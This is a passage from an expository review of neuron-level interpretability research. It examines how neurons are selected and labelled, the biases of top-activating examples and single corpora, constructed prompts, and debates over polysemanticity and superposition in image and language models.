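4. Intervention: they set the chosen neurons to zero, and compared the result with that for random neurons from the same layers.
5. Overlap: they compared the selections across datasets and models. On Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

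The overlaps partly support the original claim. Random sets of ten and eight neurons would have a neuron in common less than once in 4,000 tries, so four shared neurons can't be luck. The selections for Gemma and MedGemma also both included the same neuron in layer 16. But the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on the BioASQ questions even though the NQ-Open and BioASQ selections shared no neurons. So information about hallucination must be available from different sets of neurons, much as Donnelly and Roegiest could still read sentiment after deleting the sentiment unit.

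The intervention is less convincing than the other checks. Setting Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but setting random neurons to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons were chosen. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test compared the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control. It is also odd that accuracy fell, since removing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities.

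The paper concludes that detection and localisation are separate claims. Its classifiers support the claim that a few neurons can be enough to detect a hallucination. A name like "hallucination neurons" also suggests that the model handles hallucination in these neurons and not others, but the correlation, stability and penalty checks all count against that. Both models come from one family, so results may differ in other families.

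Other formulas select other kinds of neurons. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank neurons by how consistently they contribute when a model works in one subject area, such as code or mathematics. At each token, the researchers measure how far a neuron's output pushes in the direction of its layer's total update. They average this over many tokens and subtract an uncertainty penalty, which is larger when the contribution varies more.

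A steady neuron that contributes 0.5 on each of 100 tokens has the same average as an occasional one that contributes 50 on one token and nothing on the other 99. Under Wang and colleagues' default settings, the steady neuron scores about 0.47 and the occasional one scores zero. A ranking by strongest response would put the occasional neuron far ahead. That neuron might be an easily interpreted detector of something rare, but whether anyone inspects it depends on the ranking.

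Wang and colleagues also offer a filter that skips neurons with high scores on a second, reference set of texts. This makes sense if the goal is to disable a model's coding ability without affecting its other abilities. But the neurons that pass will look specialised partly because the filter has removed the general-purpose ones, so the list can't show that coding depends mainly on specialised neurons.

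### A framework against anecdotes

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, objects to accepting a neuron's label because the neuron responds selectively to the right inputs. Bocini traces this habit partly to neuroscientists' reports of "concept cells", such as one that responded to the actor Jennifer Aniston. The thesis proposes four measures, each between 0 and 1, and averages them:

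- Selectivity: how well the neuron's activation separates images of the concept from other images.
- Causal impact: how far the model's output moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- Robustness: how stable the activation remains when noise, shuffled patches or small adversarial changes alter an image that people can still recognise.
- Human consistency: how often people recognise the concept in images that strongly activate the neuron, including artificial images designed to do so.

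Bocini tried this on ten of CLIP's units, which are image filters and not MLP neurons. The table gives four of the ten.

| Label | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

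The four neurons are indistinguishable by selectivity, and all ten score at least 0.999. Their scores differ more on the other measures. The puppy neuron separates puppies from everything else almost perfectly in clean pictures, but its activation changes drastically in altered pictures that people still recognise as puppies. It would look as good as the fire neuron in a gallery of clean pictures.

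The ten neurons came from earlier publications and from screening for neurons that separate a concept from control images. Choosing neurons for high selectivity guarantees that their selectivity scores will be similar. Bocini presents this similarity as evidence that selectivity alone hides differences, but among all 2,560 units in the layer, selectivity might vary a great deal and be quite informative.

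The human scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on how recognisable the images are. The participants, all English speakers, had to name the main content of each picture with two nouns, which may have been harder for a picture of Arabic script than for one of a fire. Bocini also reports that an average of the other three measures predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone. However, the rank correlation is only 0.33, and ten unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that large about a third of the time.

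The framework is still useful once a neuron has been chosen, because it provides four kinds of evidence instead of one. It doesn't address how the neuron was chosen. Applying it to 100 random units would address that too, though each unit would need its own images and human ratings.

### What one vivid neuron can establish

In fairness, people who study vivid neurons may never have meant to estimate what share of neurons are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues point to the work on curve detectors, in which Cammarata and others devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of neurons in an image model, aiming to prove that at least some neurons are interpretable. One solid case is enough to prove that, so it makes sense to look for it among promising candidates.

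Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in a one-layer language model that appears to respond to base64, a way of writing data as a jumble of letters and digits that often turns up in web addresses. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron's output goes straight into the scores for the next token, so they could calculate its effect from the weights. The neuron raises the scores of jumbled mixed-case tokens and lowers those of common English words, as expected if it helps the model continue a base64 string. This finding doesn't depend on whether the model's other neurons can be interpreted. Elhage and colleagues present such neurons as selected examples, separately from their ratings of a random sample.

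Careful tests of one neuron support claims about that neuron and about what training can produce. They can refute a general claim such as "language models never have single neurons for a concept", and they can suggest a mechanism for researchers to look for in other models. Some findings matter even if they are rare. If one neuron in CLIP links the Middle East with terrorism, the developers have reason to investigate it even if no other neuron is like it.

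A hand-picked neuron can't support claims about "most neurons" or "a typical neuron", or about one model being more readable than another. It also can't show that the model handles a concept only in that neuron, as the hallucination neurons demonstrate. One well-tested neuron is enough to support the claim that Qwen3-8B has a neuron for loud noises, but the claim that Qwen3-8B stores its concepts in single neurons needs at least a random sample. A first reading of 100 neurons, at one minute each, takes less than two hours.

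## What the strongest examples show and what they hide

Even when neurons are chosen at random, a person sees only a little of the text that each one responds to. A list of top-activating examples contains only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, all drawn from the text collection, or corpus, that the researcher ran through the model. Either restriction can lead to a clear label that fits only a small part of the neuron's behaviour.

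### A label that fits 2% of the firings

Suppose a neuron's activation is never negative, and it fires on a million tokens in a corpus, with activations up to 10. Of these tokens, 20,000 come from text about earthquakes, and their activations lie between 8 and 10, with an average of 9. The other 980,000 come from recipes, insurance contracts, football reports and many other kinds of text, and their activations are all below 8, with an average of 1. Someone who reads the top 20 passages will find that they are all about earthquakes and label the neuron "earthquakes".

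The 20 earthquake passages are no coincidence. If earthquake passages were no more likely to rank highly than the others, the chance of finding 20 of them at the top would be 0.02^20, or about 1 in 10^34. The neuron does respond most strongly to earthquakes, and new earthquake reports would probably make it fire. But its firing doesn't show that a text is about earthquakes, because that is true only 2% of the time it fires. Someone reading down the list would take very long to discover this, because the first 20,000 passages are all about earthquakes.

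The label is more misleading the more the weaker firings affect the rest of the network. A neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream, so the sum of its activations is one reasonable measure of its effect. Earthquakes contribute 20,000 × 9 = 180,000 out of a total of 1,160,000, or about 16%. If the effect on later layers grew with the square of the activation, the earthquakes' share could be as high as about 62%, but the label would still miss more than a third of the neuron's effect.

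### Sampling the whole range

The remedy is to read passages from every level of activation. Different ways of doing this give quite different impressions of the same neuron. The table shows what a researcher who reads 100 passages could expect.

| How the researcher picks 100 passages | Expected number about earthquakes |
|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | 100 |
| At random from all firings | 2 |
| 10 from each tenth of the firings, ranked by strength | 2 |
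| 10 from each step of activation (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on) | 20 |
| At random, with chances proportional to activation | 16 |

A purely random sample can miss what the neuron responds to most strongly, which is the opposite fault to a top list. A random sample of 20 passages would include no earthquakes about two thirds of the time. Dividing the firings into ranked tenths helps only partly, because the top tenth contains 100,000 firings and only a fifth of them are about earthquakes. Equal steps of activation show the pattern best, since every passage above 8 is about earthquakes and none of the others are. But these steps make earthquakes look ten times as common as they are, so the researcher needs to record how many firings each step contains.

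Cammarata suspects that percentiles (the ranked approach) are more common because they are easier to think about, and opposes applying one standard to all neurons. A gated neuron can have both negative and positive activations, so a sample of its whole range has to include the most negative and the most positive.

Passages that activate a neuron weakly sometimes only broaden its label. Cammarata describes a Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Someone could reasonably count either neuron as having one job or several, so Cammarata warns that the share of neurons with one main job depends heavily on how far into the weak activations one looks.

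### How much the weaker activations matter

Researchers studying image models examined this problem first. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that automatic methods for describing image neurons had concentrated on roughly the top 0.5% of activations. The paper divides the whole range of activations into bands, describes each one separately, and finds that different bands of the same neuron get different descriptions.

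Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They used ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and treated each filter as a neuron, with its average value over the picture as its activation. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test photographs. Then they ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest activation.

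| Photographs included | Share of the effect, first layer | Share, last group of layers | Share, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

A photograph in the top 100 matters seven to eight times as much as an average one, so the strongest examples are a sensible place to start. But more than 98% of the effect comes from the other photographs. The measure may somewhat exaggerate the importance of these other photographs because it adds up the size of every change, whether the unit helped or hurt, so tens of thousands of tiny, haphazard changes can outweigh a hundred large ones.

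Their unit 136 closely resembles the earthquake neuron. At high activations it responds to snow and skiing, and at lower ones to dogs and similar animals. Sled dogs might link the two. Unit 140 responds to birds across most of its activation range, but to different kinds at different levels. Top examples would give a roughly correct label for unit 140 and a badly incomplete one for unit 136, and a reader could not tell from either list whether its label was incomplete.

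Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a weighted sum, such as

predicted activation = 2.78 × P(snowmobile) + 2.60 × P(ski) + 1.97 × P(sled) + …

where P(ski) is the probability that the picture shows a ski. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training pictures, strong and weak, and allow at most ten concepts. A formula like this makes a prediction for any picture, so other people can check it on new ones. It can also only use concepts that somebody put on the list beforehand, which gives up the main advantage of reading by hand.

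There may be little to find in a neuron's lowest activations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that removing activations from the lower bands of an image network changed its predictions about as much as removing the highest ones. But the descriptions of some bands combined colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue", and most neurons shared these descriptions. The thesis calls the activations in these bands unspecialised, meaning that nobody can link them to a specific behaviour.

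Current language models seem to depend more on strong activations than these image models do. Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations raises a model's loss only slightly, and they report that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. Even this narrower range is much wider than a top-20 list. In a million tokens, the top 3% is 30,000 activations, and 20 passages are less than 0.1% of those. In the earthquake example, where I counted only tokens on which the neuron fires, a third of those 30,000 would be about something else.

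### One neuron, three labels

The second restriction is the choice of corpus. Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons, citing *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns sentences into vectors, on 624,712 pieces of text from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

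BERT adds a marker to the start of each input, and the vector at this marker in the last layer often serves as a summary of the sentence. This vector has 768 coordinates. The researchers called each coordinate a neuron and ranked the sentences by its value.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to that way of phrasing a question. In the question-answering passages, they described events on particular dates, such as a plan for a football stadium in June 2006 and an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have found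 the neuron easy to label and had no reason to doubt the label.

To find out how common this was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, and others were the top ten for a random direction, which is a weighted combination of all 768 coordinates. The rest were ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, meaning a topic, phrase or grammatical form that fit at least three of the ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw.

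| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a random neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sentences than in the top lists, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. Those in the top lists also fitted more sentences, an average of 6.8 out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the few sets of random sentences that had a pattern. But a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one pattern across the four corpora, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 per neuron, after merging those that meant the same thing.

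The 80% is therefore the share of lists that contained a pattern, and doesn't measure how many neurons have a stable meaning. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron lists from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from the novels. With only 25 lists in total, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%, so the two-point gap between neurons and random directions is too small to show a difference.

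### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three explanations for the changing patterns. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector alone with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions of the vector space. In a space with just two coordinates, for example, the Quora questions might lie near (0, 0) and the novels near (0, 10). A question at (5, 0) and a sentence from a novel at (5, 10) would both have a value of 5 on the first coordinate. Each may top its own corpus's list, although the two are far apart and have little in common.

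The second explanation concerns why there should be any pattern at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence about a song is near the edge of the space in some direction, others are probably there too. The researchers distinguish three ways in which a concept could be arranged:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics were one, then moving along its direction from any starting point would lead to more and more sentences about mathematics.
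- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster without a direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

People who read the top ten sentences can easily mistake a local concept for a global one. To test for this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten are just a cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without.

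That difference is statistically clear overall (p = 0.0004), but it is convincing in only two of the four corpora separately. The numbers don't fully support the conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clusters. Even the higher score is close to zero, although the score also depends on how finely one divides the distances. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the test can't distinguish a local concept from a global one, since sentences that share a global concept may also be close together. Their stronger argument is that a pattern that changes with the corpus can't be global.

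Unusual sentences made the problem worse in the Quora questions. The 1% of questions farthest from the rest took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric in a Dr. Dre song was on 56 of the 768 lists. Several neurons responded most to sentences with quotation marks inside quotation marks. The song questions for neuron 221 have these too, so its first label may have come partly from odd punctuation. However, the changing patterns persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10%.

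The third explanation is human error. One annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 sets of sentences, while another recorded 23 patterns for 40 sets. A difference this large suggests that some patterns came more from the annotator than from the text.

Even so, Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence of global directions. They took 915 tokens common to all four corpora, sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. About 13,000 pairs, or 1.9%, showed one in all four corpora. Five random values have a 1.7% chance of falling in order, but the chance of this happening in four independent corpora is about 1 in 13 million. Most of the tokens that showed a trend for many neurons were grammatical words such as "can",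 "is" and "that". "God" was an exception, with 76 neurons. A reader looking for a topic in ten sentences would be unlikely to notice a gradual change in how often "can" appears.

### Whether the result applies to MLP neurons

These "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. The study did not test MLP neurons, which could do better.

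The BERT study also used one vector for each whole sentence, whereas a neuron in a model like Qwen3-8B has an activation at every token. Readers of BERT's top sentences couldn't see which word had produced the high value, so they were more likely to see a shared topic as the explanation than if the relevant token had been highlighted. The researchers looked closely only at the last layer, but they believe the same thing happens earlier in the network, based on an informal look at layers 2 and 7.

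Regardless of these details, a neuron's label will miss any pattern that is absent from the corpus. A neuron that responds to both chess and castles would be labeled "castles" based on a collection of travel guides that never mention chess. How often this leads to wrong labels for MLP neurons has to be measured, and can't be inferred from BERT's 2.5 patterns per neuron.

### Larger and more varied corpora

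Using more text can make a neuron's response to a rare phrase easier to notice. A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about twice in the 20-million-token sample that Gerstner and Schütze used for GLUScope, and about 1,000 times in the 10-billion-token corpus that Tigges and colleagues used. Two occurrences could easily go unnoticed, while 1,000 could fill a neuron's list of strongest examples many times over.

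Making a dataset larger can't make up for a lack of variety, because ten billion tokens of Quora questions would still contain few scenes from novels. The system in *NeuronScope* (2026) combines a million chat conversations with a large collection of web text. It describes neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B using passages from both sources that strongly activate them, and counts the distinct concepts it finds for each neuron.

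Merging several corpora into one ranking can hide the problem, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in each pair of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. A merged top ten would then come entirely from one corpus, and the label would be the same as if the researcher had never used the other. Keeping a separate list for each corpus avoids this and takes little extra work.

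The corpus also affects which units get a label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which examines automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, notes that the number of features it could score varied with the corpus and that this introduces a small selection bias. A unit that never fires on the chosen text has no top examples to read, and it may drop out of the results without being recorded as a failure.

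### Writing the input instead of finding it

A researcher can also have a computer construct text that activates a neuron, even though text can't be adjusted in small steps as an image can. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found a method that works for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. It looks for the prompt with the highest value of

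activation − λ × average surprise

where the surprise of a token measures how unlikely the model considered it, given the tokens before it. A large λ favours natural text and a small λ favours strong activation. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and give each a different λ, from 0.1 to 10.
2. For every position in each prompt, use the model's gradients to list 512 replacement tokens that seem likely to raise the score.
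3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token at a time.
4. Score all 256 variants and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from there, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Thompson and colleagues ran this search 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". They found that the neuron also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and very strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example". Few people write like that, so a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find these combinations. Constructed prompts that were about as predictable as ordinary text reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the highest-activating passages from 500 million tokens of the model's training corpus.

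The same neuron also shows the method's weakness. Above an activation of 5, almost everything that triggered it had to do with examples, but many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. Researchers can get beyond the limits of the corpus by constructing stronger inputs, but this moves them even further towards the top of the range. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts can mislead when they aren't typical of how a neuron normally functions, and that the search may miss important kinds of prompt. The problem can be worse in image models. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built circuits that make such artificial pictures show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the network's normal behaviour.

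The method doesn't always produce a readable pattern either. Even at its strongest activations, a neuron in layer 3 responded to "depending", to numbered list items and possibly to words for components, such as "modules". A single run is also unreliable. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran it once might have seen only the mixed prompts with activations below 5. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Running it once for every neuron in Qwen3-8B would take nearly three years on one processor, and 60 runs each would take about 168 years.

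Searching existing text can work as well as constructing prompts when the inputs need to look natural. Thompson and colleagues also looked for inputs that aligned the residual stream with random directions. When they excluded implausible prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text gave slightly better results than constructing prompts. Constructing prompts is mainly useful for finding inputs that a corpus doesn't contain.

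Another approach is to write text that fits a proposed label and see whether the unit fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a learned feature that seemed dead, meaning no text had activated it. The researchers looked at the words the feature makes more likely, derived a description about gaming and game mechanics, and used it to find text that did activate the feature. Tigges and colleagues had new passages generated from descriptions of neurons, and some activated the neurons more strongly than anything in their 10-billion-token corpus.

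This is good evidence that the label names something the neuron responds to, but no evidence that the label is complete. A writer given the label "snow" would produce snowy scenes that strongly activated something like Oikarinen and Weng's unit 136, and would never think to try dogs. Testing for completeness requires inputs that the label didn't suggest.

### Unusual text

In November 2026, four days after Tigges and colleagues published their results, the LessWrong user testingthewaters raised this problem in a short post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The user asked which prompts and documents the results came from and argued that the answer matters a great deal. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Such behaviour may occur on text unlike anything in the corpus, where a label that works only on familiar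 text would help little.

The post proposes several kinds of text for further tests. One is prompts that require in-context learning, where the model has to pick up a new pattern from the prompt itself. For instance, a researcher could invent a random system with hidden states, list some of its recent outputs and ask the model to predict the next one. The prompt would have no topic in the usual sense, so a label such as "earthquakes" or "legal contracts" would not show what a neuron contributes. The post also suggests strings of random words, and "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which are notorious for producing strange behaviour. Other candidates are the system prompts and guiding documents that developers emphasise in later training, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

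testingthewaters reports no experiments, so the post gives no evidence that the labels fail on such text. Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron offers a little evidence that they might hold up, since it kept responding to the same idea through misspellings and near-gibberish. But that is one neuron in an older model, and the search was looking for whatever activated it most. The passages that Tigges and colleagues constructed don't answer the objection either, because they followed from the descriptions under test. A more direct test would be to run neurons that already have labels on these unusual texts, and count how often they fire strongly where the label gives no reason to expect it.

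## Whether a neuron has one job or several

A researcher can draw neurons at random, read passages from the whole range of activation and use several corpora, and still find a neuron whose passages are half about cats and half about cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when they look at what activates it and see two or more things that seem unrelated. The term describes that observation and doesn't explain why one neuron responds to them all.

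Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. Training gave the features overlapping directions, so each hidden unit carried part of several features. Many people use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but a neuron can appear polysemantic for other reasons, so evidence against superposition doesn't show that each neuron has one job.

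### Three features in two neurons

The smallest example has two neurons and three features, say cats, cars and poems, each either present (1) or absent (0). The two activations define a point on a plane. The most even way to fit three directions on a plane is to put them 120 degrees apart:

cats = (1, 0)

cars = (−0.5, 0.87)

poems = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the directions of whatever is present, so the activations are

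neuron A = cats − 0.5 × cars − 0.5 × poems

neuron B = 0.87 × cars − 0.87 × poems

To recover a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If only cats are present, the dot product is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and poems. The −0.5 is interference, the effect of one feature on the value computed for another. ReLU changes it to zero, so the layer recovers all three features exactly.

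| Present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Recovered: cats, cars, poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cars | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| poems | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| cats and cars | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Inspecting neuron A shows cats at the positive end and an even mixture of cars and poems at the negative end. Cars and poems share that end only because the plane has no room to separate them further. They are still distinguishable in the network because neuron B has opposite signs for the two, but inspecting neuron A alone can't show this.

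Interference does harm only when features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network without superposition could use one neuron for cats and one for cars and ignore poems. Its squared error would be 1 whenever a poem came up, or p on average. The network with superposition makes an error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

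0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present 1% of the time, superposition's average error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the network that ignores poems. If each is present half the time, superposition is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.5). The two are equal at about 46%, so superposition reduces error only when features are rarer than that. It also works better in larger spaces, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, with far less interference than −0.5.

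The two hidden units in this example are plain sums, which makes them more like coordinates of the residual stream than MLP neurons. If each unit applied ReLU to its sum, as older MLP neurons do, a poem would produce (0, 0), the same as an input with nothing in it. The example therefore doesn't carry over to MLP layers unchanged, though training might find other directions that avoid this problem.

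### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features, cats along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. A researcher who measured activity along those two directions instead of neuron by neuron would find one feature on each.

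A neuron may also have a single job that the reader hasn't thought of. A network can multiply two quantities by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

with some neurons tracking x + y and others x − y. A neuron that tracks x + y is strongly active when either quantity is large. Someone who thinks in terms of x and y will report two triggers, although the neuron does one thing. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes a related proposal, that networks encode relations between features as well as the features themselves. A neuron that responds to two concepts might then be computing something about how they combine.

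Finally, the neuron may look mixed because the researcher's tools are poor, or because the researcher missed a connection between two things that seem unrelated. These two possibilities are central to the argument that began in October 2026.

### The older evidence for mixtures

The most famous polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, reported that it "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector in one layer fed into a group of units in the next layer that mostly seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition. Pictures rarely show a car and a dog in the same place, so the network could store "car" across the dog units and recover it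 later.

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks then showed that training can produce such arrangements, but not that it does so in large networks. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and coauthors looked for them in real language models by training probes limited to a handful of neurons at a time. They found some neurons devoted to a single feature, and some features that the probes could read reliably only by combining several mixed neurons. Shone and Dunlap list this work among the reasons researchers turned to other methods.

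Two attempts in the same year to interpret neurons in bulk also had discouraging results. Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

Many researchers still hold this view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. Their experiment, on a one-layer transformer, doesn't set out to test this assumption. Of all this evidence, only the 2023 studies examined MLP neurons in trained language models. The two cases from *Zoom In* came from one image network, but they did much to convince people that superposition was the explanation.

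### Cammarata's case against it

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and begins by claiming that both of the *Zoom In* examples were mistakes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata re-examined them. The earlier researchers had relied on computer-built images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained a huge number of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not the unit represented animals.

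Cammarata's team kept the images closer to what happens when the network processes real photographs, and also looked at what made the unit's activation most negative. The cat-and-car unit now appeared to detect V shapes. It responded positively to a fox's pointed face, flames, the tapering front of a car, and jets of water spreading from a fireboat, and negatively to round things such as balls and wheels.

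The team reinterpreted the car circuit too. According to 高, they traced signals through it and cut connections to see what changed, and concluded that the "dog" units respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The signals then pass into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network reads out the combination that was supposed to hide the car. Cammarata never saw another example of this kind of circuit and knows of no other in print.

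Almost no unit in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense. Cammarata's explanation is that the network's design overloads its late layers. In a version with newer design features but the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had units for particular cars.

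In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition happens because a network has too few neurons, the ten units should have each responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, they were interpretable but broad. One of them responded to curves and rings that about ten separate curve detectors had handled before.

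This is good evidence that having too few neurons for the features doesn't always produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but it's a weaker test of superposition than it seems. Superposition helps a network only when features are rare, so Elhage and colleagues' account would predict little of it for features that are common enough. Curves occur somewhere in almost every photograph, although any particular curve is rarer at a particular spot. A fairer test would use a layer that has too few neurons for its features and whose features seldom occur together.

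Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* instead of superposition. As a network trains, a neuron starts responding to things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though the grouping looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only "iy" and "do it yourself". When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the units that were hardest to interpret, he found that they had expanded to related features in this way.

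If all of this is right, the two best-known examples no longer support superposition, and a mixed neuron may be the result of ordinary learning. Superposition could still occur in language models, which have a different architecture and far more rare features to store. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

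### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between Cammarata's and the older one. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she argues that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained networks that are too small to fit everything there is to learn. A network large enough to fit it all would not need compression anywhere.

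Linsefors gives four reasons. One is that if both the stream and the neurons held overlapping features, interference would build up until it drowned out the computation. Another is that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 108 neurons for every dimension of its stream, so most of the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

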